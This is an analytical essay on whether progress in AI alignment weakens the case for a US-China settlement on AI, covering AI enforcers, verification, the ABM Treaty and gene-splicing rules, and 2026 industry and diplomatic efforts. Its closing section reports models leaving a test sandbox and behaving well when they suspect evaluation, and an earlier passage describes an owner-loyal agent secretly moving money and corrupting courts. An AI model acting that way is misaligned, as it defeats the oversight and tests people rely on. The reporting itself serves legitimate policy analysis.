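The essay predicts that leaders will rely on AI to run their armies and economies long before anyone proposes a deal of this kind. Those AIs would negotiate the terms and explain why the alternative was worse. Leaders would not need to trust the AIs absolutely, only to believe that the deal was better than a war or than falling hopelessly behind within months.

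Developers would need much better methods than they had in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that nobody could then say with certainty why an AI had made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. It concludes that the training methods of the time did not produce agents that people could trust not to disempower humanity if given the ability. An enforcer with its own weapons would have that ability, so using AI to enforce a settlement requires alignment to succeed to a much higher standard than a race does. A government in a hurry may accept a 10% risk that its own AI will escape control, but two governments choosing a permanent shared enforcer presumably wouldn't.

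### Starting with small agreements

*Freeing Thucydides* allows for a settlement reached in stages. It predicts that small agreements will grow into larger ones, perhaps very quickly, because countries that have found acceptable terms would rather put their weapons permanently out of use than leave the balance of power open to challenge.

A modest first agreement might resemble the test case in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size, and a joint secretariat would check their records of chip use. Both could keep developing AI, but neither could surprise the other. If AI inspectors did this work well for a few years, the two governments might let them police a limit on development, and later the division of the proceeds.

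A country that expects to grow stronger may stop this process early and wait for better terms, unless its rivals offer it more now. Daley sees a similar limit at the first step. Advance warning appeals to both sides when neither expects a small lead to last. If a lead might become permanent, the leader has no reason to take part, because warning the laggard gives up part of that lead. Daley notes that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

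### Ways of building an enforcer

Moorhouse's essay for Forethought describes several mechanisms that could hold a great-power deal together. One is a self-commitment device, which each country would build for itself. A country could hand some decisions to an AI that would retaliate against a breach even when retaliating no longer served any purpose. The Soviet Dead Hand system, designed to launch nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders, worked on the same principle. Unlike Dead Hand, an AI could respond to a small breach with a small punishment. A country could also install an AI that would damage the country's own assets if its government broke the deal. Either way, the other side would have to confirm that the device did what its owner claimed.

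The United States and China might also build an impartial military together, run by AI and strong enough to stop either country from breaking the terms of a settlement. Moorhouse thinks a world police force has never been feasible because any force strong enough to do the job would be worth capturing. A government could bribe, threaten or replace human commanders. An AI might be much harder to corrupt if the two countries had designed its motives together and made them resistant to tampering.

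The rivals could also merge gradually by centralising functions they now perform separately, until neither could easily manage alone. European countries did this with trade policy, competition rules and, in some cases, currency, partly to make war between them less likely. The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib proposed would be a similar step. Merging requires less of AI than the other mechanisms do, but it took European countries decades, and a race may be over in a few years.

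Moorhouse points out that rivals could combine these mechanisms, but that the most promising ones might seem too strange and untested to the people in charge.

### An AI that serves its owner too well

Alignment in the usual sense doesn't produce an enforcer, and it may make a settlement harder to enforce. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, gives the example of two firms, X and Y, that consider a deal to split the profits from advanced AI and follow the same minimum safety measures, so that neither has to race. After signing, Y could build an AI agent to make its shareholders as rich as possible. That agent could secretly create another agent, which would earn money outside the company and post cheques directly to the shareholders. Y would never hold the money, so X couldn't claim its share even if it found out. Y's agent might also corrupt the courts. X can foresee all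 this, so it doesn't sign.

Y's agent is perfectly aligned with its owners. O'Keefe's solution is to make AI agents follow the law as well as their owners' wishes. Both firms would agree to use only law-following agents above a certain level of ability, tell those agents that the contract binds them, and let a neutral inspector check them confidentially. Neither firm could use AI in a dispute unless the other had equal access to it, and any ambiguity in the contract would be read in the way that restrained the agents more. O'Keefe claims only that such a contract would give each firm much more assurance than it would otherwise have.

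This greatly narrows the kind of progress that supports the reply. An owner can make promises that others can believe if research makes its AI reliably follow a rule, even against the owner's wishes. Research that makes an AI faithful to its owner instead raises the value of winning and makes secret breaches easier. The techniques may overlap, but a developer in a race has every reason to perfect an AI that is faithful to it and little reason to build one that would hold it to a rule.

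*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a way to enforce a treaty without building an enforcer. Countries would publicly agree in advance that whoever breaks the treaty should lose more than it gained, so any future superintelligence would know how to remedy the breach. By the figures in the table above, a 63% chance that the winning AI would take everything from a treaty-breaker would be enough to deter both sides. But the treaty-breaker will have built that AI. The punishment is plausible if the AI is aligned with broadly shared human values, but the agreement would not bind an AI that obeys only its owner.

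Even faithful agents need terms that still make sense after advanced AI arrives. O'Keefe distinguishes between not knowing which future will happen and not knowing which futures are possible, or finding the actual one too unfamiliar to have planned for. A contract can list what each side owes in every foreseeable case, but not in cases nobody has imagined. O'Keefe therefore recommends that the parties agree now to be bound by some later decisions, within limits set now. They could name an arbitrator, write broad standards instead of exact rules, or give one side an option, which is an offer the other can't withdraw.

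A reader of that work worried that flexible terms would help whoever became powerful in the meantime, just when everyone else needed a firm promise. O'Keefe granted that this risk sometimes makes flexibility not worth having. An AI arbitrator that neither side could influence would make flexible terms much less risky, so a laggard would have less need to insist on a specific number.

### Whether both sides can check it

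Each rival will wonder whether the enforcer secretly works for the other. Suppose each puts the same probability on this and would get nothing if it were true. The next table shows the highest probability at which some deal is still possible, given an enforcement cost of 0.03.

| | Racing, to both together | Settling, to both together | Highest tolerable chance of a rigged enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
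| Dangerous race | 0.60 | 0.87 | 31% |
| Safer race | 0.90 | 0.92 | 2% |
| Safer race, 10% risk of war | 0.81 | 0.92 | 12% |
| No misalignment, 10% risk of war | 0.90 | 0.97 | 7% |

Rivals with safe technology would need to be almost sure of an enforcer before accepting it, whereas frightened rivals could accept one they only half trusted. So better alignment helps the reply only if it also makes the enforcer much easier to check. Risk aversion lowers the trust required when the race is close. In Moorhouse's example with logarithmic utility, two evenly matched countries that split everything equally could tolerate a 46% chance that the enforcer is rigged. A leader with a 90% chance of winning and a 70% share could tolerate only about 6%.

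Rival governments have struggled to trust the same machine even when it was much simpler than an AI. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed on a computer chip that both could trust, despite decades of arms-control talks. Each trusted only its own chips and feared that the other's spies would hide something in the design. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* is more hopeful about building verification directly into AI chips, and compares this to the secure subsystem inside every iPhone. But an iPhone's owner only has to trust Apple, whereas a chip used to enforce a treaty has to be trusted by two governments that both suspect whoever made it.

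Inspection also exposes secrets. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could have told underground tests from earthquakes, but they could also have spied, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley argues that AI makes this dilemma worse, because a tool that detects more cheating in a rival's records will also reveal more about the rival's legitimate work.

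A trusted AI could ease that problem. It could examine everything and report only whether somebody had broken the rules, which no human inspector could credibly promise to do. Inspection is the part of the reply most likely to work early, because an inspector doesn't need weapons and its mistakes would be easier to correct. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust between the two countries. They would still have to trust the inspector, and each has better reasons to trust one it helped build.

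### Whose interests it would protect

An enforcer strong enough to stop a great power from leaving a deal could also stop everyone else from changing it. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that the settlement would serve whoever held power when it was made. If the AIs were personally loyal to political leaders, the leaders of the major powers could agree to take everything from everyone else and make that permanent. Unlike the rulers of past empires, an AI ruler need not die or face rivals.

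*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes dividing control to guard against this. An international body would restrict access to computing power and models, while states would keep ways of stopping that body, ranging from collective off-switches to intervention by a single state in extreme cases. This division of control is hard to get right with only two great powers. If either can switch the enforcer off alone, the leader will do so when it decides to break the deal, but if both must agree, the one that benefits from a malfunction can refuse.

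Giving the enforcer a narrow task would limit the damage. It could stop any country from conquering the others or building a forbidden system, while leaving laws, borders and the division of new resources open to revision. *Freeing Thucydides* allows for this, since parties that value an open future could choose to keep one. But a laggard that wants a guaranteed share of the proceeds needs the enforcer to protect that share too, which would fix more of the settlement for people who had no part in it.

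### The order in which things would have to happen

The essay doesn't predict when AI enforcement will become possible. It suggests that "a billion saintly human-level AIs might suffice", but also that building trust and verification methods could be slow, and that one country might gain a decisive advantage first. If the chance of a country gaining that advantage is 20% each year, an enforcer two years away has a 64% chance of arriving in time, and one five years away has a 33% chance. A commenter on the essay raised the worse possibility that rivals who can't bear the uncertainty will go to war before any enforcer is ready.

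A developer will probably learn to trust its own AI well before a foreign government can check it, because the developer sees the training data, experiments and failures. This order is unfavourable to a settlement. In the meantime, the leader fears racing much less, the laggard has no reason to believe the leader's promises, and the enforcer that would solve the problem doesn't exist. If the leader wins during this period, it will have no use for an enforcer.

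For the reply to succeed, the rivals would have to make a limited agreement while they still feared the race and neither was sure of winning it. They would have to police it by ordinary means, such as inspectors and chip records, until they had developed AI that both could verify. They would then have to hand enforcement to that AI before the leader became confident that it could break away and win. Moorhouse's result that a deal to share power is worth most while the winner is unknown supports this order.

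Alignment research would also have to produce methods that let outsiders check whose interests an AI serves before, or at least along with, the methods that make its owner comfortable using it. Rivals could make this more likely by working together on verification from the start, when neither has a finished system to hide.

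## Two agreements made in fear and what became of them

A limited agreement signed out of fear would have to survive the years when alignment research makes the race look safer. Two agreements from the 1970s faced a similar test. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from defending themselves against each other's nuclear missiles, and it lasted thirty years. In 1974, biologists began restricting their own gene-splicing experiments, but most of the restrictions were gone within a decade.

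### A treaty to stay vulnerable

A nuclear power might be tempted to strike first if it could destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest in flight. Fearing this, its enemy would have reason to fire early in a crisis. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in 1961 that both sides would be safer if neither could escape retaliation, according to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the nuclear arms talks. A ban on missile defences would also spare each side from building more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences.

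The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended areas each, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in each area. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area per country. Neither side could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The treaty had no end date, and the two sides were to review it every five years. Both had to agree to any amendment, but either could leave on six months' notice under the "extraordinary events" clause.

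Fear was not the only motive for signing. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that President Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted a large missile defence because he expected American electronics to beat anything the Soviets could build. In 1969 the Senate funded the first phase only because the vice president broke a tie. Laird concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest, and backed a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same low level. He and his allies made sure the treaty allowed research and some testing, and the Pentagon and White House staff insisted on the exit clause. They saw the treaty as a way to hold the Soviets back until the United States had the technology and political support to build a large defence. Other officials supported the same text because they thought missile defence would always be dangerous.

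### The search for a way out

In a March 1983 speech, reproduced by the Center for History and New Media, President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), aimed to intercept missiles in flight, partly from space. Reagan promised to stay within the treaty, but Soviet leaders saw SDI as preparation for a first strike.

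The programme soon raised the question of what the treaty allowed. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser said on television that it permitted the development and testing of defences based on new physical principles, such as lasers, although the administration had previously told Congress that it did not. In a memo written the next day, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, Nitze advised against provoking a dispute with Congress and the allies, since the traditional reading allowed everything in the planned five-year, $26 billion programme. Reagan's directive, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), called the broader reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within the traditional one.

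By February 1987 his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted to change that. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987), which are not verbatim, Weinberger argued that the "astonishing success" of SDI had made the strict reading very costly, but conceded that there was nothing yet to deploy. At another meeting, he complained that engineers had redesigned an intercept test to miss its target (State Department, *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*).

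The treaty survived this optimism. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said they did not know enough to choose a system for 1993, the earliest date under discussion. Secretary of State George Shultz reported that the Chiefs unanimously thought a Soviet withdrawal from the treaty would hurt the United States. Congress could also cut the programme's funding. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reported that by 1987 both countries had kept to the narrow reading for 15 years.

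### One word at Reykjavik

The hope of a technical escape did more damage to a new agreement. When Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev proposed that both countries halve their strategic arms in five years and eliminate the rest in the next five. During those ten years, neither would leave the ABM Treaty, and both would confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records that Reagan accepted the ten years and said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and that Gorbachev agreed. But Reagan would not accept the word "laboratory", because he had promised Americans that he would not give up SDI and wanted insurance against a future madman with missiles. Gorbachev would not disarm while the United States tested a defence against the weapons he had left. The meeting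 ended without an agreement.

Neither leader knew whether the missile defence would ever work. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) notes that Gorbachev's own scientists had told him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat it cheaply. Reagan offered to share the technology, but a Soviet negotiator said that the American plan required "an exceptional level of trust". Less than three weeks after the summit, Gorbachev was ready to allow tests in the air and on the ground, but not in space.

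The two countries probably would not have carried out the larger bargain. The American military said that even giving up only ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces, and Reagan's follow-up directive left out the abolition of all nuclear weapons. Reykjavik is good evidence that an unproven way out of a danger can stop countries from signing a deal, but weaker evidence that the deal would have lasted if they had signed it.

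SDI may also have helped produce a different deal. American talking points quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* credited it with bringing the Soviets back to the negotiating table. Over the next few years Moscow gave up most of its conditions. It agreed to halve its heaviest missiles, from 308 to 154, and in September 1989 it stopped demanding new limits on missile defence as a condition for cutting offensive weapons. It signed START I in 1991 without those limits, and could only declare that it might leave the treaty if the United States left the ABM Treaty. *Negotiating Primacy* concludes that START I reflected the American idea of stability much more than the Soviet one.

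As in the simple bargaining model, the side with the better alternative got the better terms. It is hard to say how much SDI contributed, because Gorbachev also faced a failing economy and strongly wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons.

### Why the United States left

By the late 1990s, Maurer writes, many of those who had valued the treaty as a way of gaining time thought missile defence was ready for serious testing. Small hostile states were also acquiring missiles, and even a modest defence might stop a few. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty to permit one, but Russia refused. On 13 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, President Bush gave notice of withdrawal, saying that the treaty hindered the government's efforts to protect Americans from terrorists and rogue states (Bush 2001). He also called it one of the last vestiges of the Cold War (Acronym Institute).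 The official note cited countries and other groups seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles (Arms Control Association). The withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

The United States and Russia could still destroy each other, which was the danger that the treaty was about. Putin (2001) called the withdrawal a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia, whose missiles could penetrate any such defence. But the United States now had a new use for a small defence and much less to fear from Russia's response. In 1987 American generals had worried about a Soviet Union free to build its own defences, but by 2001 the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia was far poorer.

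Hopes for missile defence were at least as high under Reagan as under Bush, yet the treaty outlasted Reagan's presidency. This suggests the change of adversary mattered more than the change in technology. Technology still mattered, since the United States would have gained little by leaving if it had nothing worth testing. Laird's side had also wanted the exit clause for roughly this situation.

It is harder to judge whether the treaty should have lasted. The immediate harm was small. In May 2002, after the withdrawal was announced, Russia signed a new treaty that cut deployed strategic warheads by well over half. But it abandoned another arms treaty, START II, the day after the withdrawal took effect. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as an answer to American missile defences. An amendment allowing a small defence might have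 served both countries better than no treaty, but Russia had reason to fear that a small system would grow.

The parallel with AI fails because missile defence and alignment differ in whom they protect. Missile defence protects one country by weakening its rival's deterrent, which is why the superpowers limited it. A method that stops one country from losing control of its AI also protects everybody else from the accident, so rivals would have no reason to ban it. A decisive strategic advantage is a closer equivalent of a missile shield, and alignment resembles a shield only when it gives one side the confidence to pursue that advantage. AI is also harder to inspect, because satellites could see large radars and launch sites but can't see what a data centre is training. Missile-defence research threatened nobody until it left the laboratory, whereas an AI system might escape control while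 its developer is still testing it.

### Rules for spliced genes

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. No laboratory is known to have broken this moratorium.

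The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required better-sealed laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The conference's published statement recommended starting with strict standards and revising them as methods improved and estimates of the risk changed.

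The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976 that set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and banned six kinds of experiment. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money for such research, though many companies said they would comply.

Evidence of safety arrived quickly. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with added genes. The same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a stray animal gene was less likely to work in bacteria. Scientists at the NIH also tested a version of the experiment that people had feared. In a laboratory with the highest level of containment, they put DNA from a mouse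 virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the start of 1979 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

So restraint faded as the danger came to seem smaller, and in this case that was the right outcome. Scientists went on to do a great many of these experiments without any known epidemic or serious accident caused by the spliced genes. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later thought even the original alarm was a mistake. Keeping the early rules would have delayed useful medicines to guard against a danger that researchers had looked for and not found.

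The evidence of safety was real, but many of the people judging it wanted to get on with their work. Several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard group needed the highest level of containment to work with human genes, so in 1978 it took its experiment to a military laboratory in England, where contamination ruined the work. Genentech, a private company, used synthetic genes that needed fewer precautions, and won the race. At the University of California in San Francisco, researchers competing to clone the rat insulin gene had used a carrier for the DNA before the NIH approved it. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that fear of losing to foreign and commercial competitors did much to loosen the rules, and that experts had narrowed the debate to accidents with a single strain of bacteria.

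### Who can change the terms

| | ABM Treaty | Gene-splicing guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Who could revise the terms | Both governments, by agreement | The NIH, advised by a committee |
| Grounds for revision | Anything both would accept | New evidence about the risk |
| How a party could leave | Six months' notice | Give up NIH money |
| What happened | No relaxation, then withdrawal | Gradual relaxation |

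The treaty was hard to revise but fairly easy to leave. It provided for regular reviews, and the first found no need for changes. But when one side eventually wanted looser terms, the other could block them, so the only choice left was to keep the whole treaty or abandon it. The guidelines could change a little at a time, so impatient scientists had less reason to reject them altogether.

Better drafting alone would not have given the ABM Treaty the same flexibility. When the NIH relaxed a rule, all the laboratories it funded gained and none became a threat to the others. Looser limits on missile defence would have helped the United States and worried Russia, whatever the evidence showed. Limits on AI development would fall between these cases. Two rivals might both welcome proof that larger systems were safe, but the leader would gain more from a higher limit. They would need to agree on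 what counted as proof before either knew whom it would favour, and let someone other than the leader judge it.

Evidence about AI is also likely to go out of date faster. The bacteria in the NIH's experiment did not become more capable every year, so a reassuring result stayed valid. Tests on one AI system may reveal little about a much stronger successor, which might also recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. The gene-splicing rules also had a margin for error, because the NIH could have tightened them again after a small accident. A treaty that relaxed its limits as evidence of safety grew would therefore need to require new evidence for each more capable system before anyone built it at full scale.

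## The 2026 efforts to slow the race

The United States and China had no such treaty in early December 2026. Over about five months that year, however, some AI company employees and then some chief executives called for slower development, six American companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and the two governments started to discuss AI with each other. Newer models also behaved better in tests than older ones. If progress on alignment reduces interest in a settlement, some sign of it might have appeared in this period.

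### Calls from inside the industry

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems largely do themselves. Such tools would make a deal easier to police.

In mid-September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The risks he lists are loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He thinks commercial competition can worsen all of them, but that refusing to build the technology might leave it to authoritarian powers.

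Amodei had sounded different in January, when he criticised people in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) for having called for extreme actions on AI in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. He probably had in mind stronger demands than a slower pace, so the two essays don't contradict each other. But he says in the September essay that his view had changed over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer.

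Amodei believes that work on the risks can succeed if it has enough time, and that companies in a race won't give it that time. When alignment research needs more time than a race allows, a deal is more valuable, as in the simple bargaining model.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay, and Axios reported in December that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed the call too. Their support doesn't show which of the essay's reasons each of them accepts. They also gave up nothing by offering it, since no rule yet required anyone to slow down.

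Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. In the simple bargaining model, the leader has the most to gain from racing, so it seems odd at first that the leader was asking for restraint.

But the leader in the model has to share the prize, whereas Amodei was proposing only to slow down. Gan notes that if every company complies equally with a common limit, they still arrive in the same order. Suppose the rivals in the dangerous race agree to slow down, which lowers the risk from 40% to 10%, and the leader keeps its 70% chance of winning. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.42 to 0.63 and the laggard's from 0.18 to 0.27. The leader gets 70% of the surplus, whereas an equal split would give it half. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position is therefore a good deal for whoever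 is ahead, and a laggard has some reason to be suspicious of the slowdown even if it shares the leader's fears.

### The November proposal

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

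The waiting period is the part that would most directly slow the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes it as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one with little human help. The wait would apply to American companies, and Finke assumed that American models were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If all progress stopped during each wait and Chinese developers never waited, three waits of 90 days or four of 60 would use up that lead. The actual loss would be smaller, since human researchers and older models could keep working. Still, a domestic speed limit is much harder to keep if China has nothing similar. This creates a motive for an international agreement, and that motive has little to do with how well aligned the models are.

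In the November essay, Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it.

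Much of the case for a slowdown depends on that theory. If careful developers fail nearly as often as careless ones, waiting 60 to 90 days achieves very little, and people who believe this would have to ask for something closer to a ban.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry, or its largest companies, gets rules that serve its own interests. His objection concerns who would benefit from the law. It would apply whether alignment was going well or badly, so it isn't an example of progress on alignment weakening the case for restraint. But it is roughly the objection a laggard in the model would be expected to raise against a limit that locks in the leader's advantage.

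### The White House accord

On 29 September, a little over two weeks after Amodei's first essay, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", usually known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The second name follows from an order Trump signed the same day, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Five of the companies develop AI (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and the sixth, Nvidia, designs the chips.

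webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the terms in detail. Each company commits itself to four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, during both training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways
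- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives all the reports.

The companies will also meet regularly to update their standards. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

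The accord therefore provides for only limited verification. The auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as the company intended, and reports to that company's own board. Gan notes that nobody has to publish the results. A rival would learn nothing from the process about how safe the company's models were or how fast it was moving, which it would need to know before agreeing to slow down itself. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

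The joint text is not a settlement in the sense used here, because it neither limits the race nor shares its proceeds. The signatories included Amodei and Musk, who had supported slowing down, but the text doesn't mention speed, and in Gan's model it wouldn't change how fast they race. Disagreement among the companies could explain the omission. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that they differed over how serious the risks were, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the text as a start that the whole industry could accept. Competition law may also have contributed. Gan cites a law firm's view that even the regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement among competitors on how fast to improve their products would presumably raise more.

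The administration also preferred voluntary measures. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, which left nobody to impose a common limit that each company might have accepted if it also bound the others.

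Because the accord requires so little, the six companies' signatures are weak evidence of how much they would give up to avoid a catastrophe. They are also weak evidence that the companies would give up nothing, because a company that wants a binding limit can still sign a voluntary text if that is the only one on offer.

### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The talks between the two governments matter more to the original argument, but they are harder to assess because most public information about them comes from one side's description.

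| Date | Commitment or claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | US announcement after a summit |
| November | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump's account of the Shenzhen talks |
| November | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the same talks |
| November | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Account by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent |
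| 19 November | Talks on nuclear risk, and more supplies of refined oil | Written declaration by the US, Russian and Chinese leaders |

Axios reported the September announcement. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke described both leaders' accounts of Shenzhen in December and noted that Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The written text in the last row is the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). News Made Clear's *White House publishes Trump, Xi and Putin peace declaration after Shenzhen summit* (2026) reports that the declaration sets no timetable for its promises.

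The two accounts of the November talks are compatible but differ in emphasis. "Guardrails" could cover many things, including rules against misuse by third parties, while "human control" suggests a fear of losing control of AI or of handing decisions to it. If each leader described the part he cared about, the two governments may have somewhat different motives for talking. They could still reach a deal, since rivals can sign the same text for different reasons, as Nixon's officials did with the ABM Treaty.

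An oral understanding is easy to reach because each side can decide later what it meant, but for the same reason it does little to reassure a rival. The incident channel may be more useful than it looks, because it could carry convincing evidence of danger, such as news that a system had escaped its developers' control. But each side would have to be willing to report its own accidents, and so reveal its weaknesses to its main rival.

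### The reasons people gave

| Who | Position | Concern or reason stated |
|---|---|---|
| AI company employees | Build tools for pacing | The speed of automated AI development |
| Amodei | Slow down, with a law but no general pause | Loss of control, misuse, economic disruption, and authoritarian powers getting AI first |
| Trump | Voluntary commitments | People who misuse AI |
| Zuckerberg | Signed the accord | Public and customer confidence that AI works as intended |
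| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | Signed the accord | Developing AI safely for humanity and the nation's prosperity |
| Bessent | Humans in military decisions | AI in war |
| Chinese government | AI under human control | Loss of control |
| Sacks | Against the November plan | Regulatory capture |

Of these concerns, loss of control is the one that progress on alignment would reduce most. Even if it disappeared, the other reasons to slow down in Amodei's September essay would still apply, although they might support a different agreement. For example, rules against bioterrorism could restrict access to models without limiting how fast companies build them.

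War was central to Katzke and Futerman's case against racing, but it plays a surprisingly small part in the 2026 efforts. The September essay's list of risks does not include a preventive attack by a rival. Bessent's account concerns how armies use AI, not whether a government might bomb data centres to stop another country from winning. Officials may worry about such an attack in private. If they don't, few decision-makers currently feel the motive for a settlement that should best survive success in alignment.

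People on both sides of the argument fear losing to a rival. Duball reports that after the White House meeting, Amodei said everyone must work together "to make sure we can win (the AI race) and win safely". A person can consistently want both to win and to win safely, but these aims conflict when safety takes extra time. Someone who wants mainly to win safely will lose interest in slowing down once winning looks safe enough, as the original argument predicts.

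### How well the models behaved

In April 2026, Rinehart reported in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that measured misalignment had dropped over 2025. The measurements come from Petri, an AI auditor that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse. A separate model then scores the result. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all improved, while xAI was "a different story altogether". Rinehart calls the overall drop substantial but gives no figures.

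Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that such automated auditors gave researchers their first alignment metric to "hill-climb on", meaning a score they can raise by trial and error. But a good score is harder to interpret if developers keep adjusting a model until the auditor stops finding faults, because they will remove many real faults but may leave the ones it can't detect. Leike still thought the scores were good evidence, and titled a post "Alignment is not solved: But it increasingly looks solvable".

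By November, Anthropic had rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In one test, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computer environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

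That is a very large improvement, if the models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

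Suppose a model considers that it may be in a test 96% of the time, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. If it otherwise leaves the sandbox at Mythos 5's rate of 39%, its overall rate would be 4% of 39%, or about 1.6%. It would look safer than Mythos 5.2 without having improved at all when it doesn't suspect a test.

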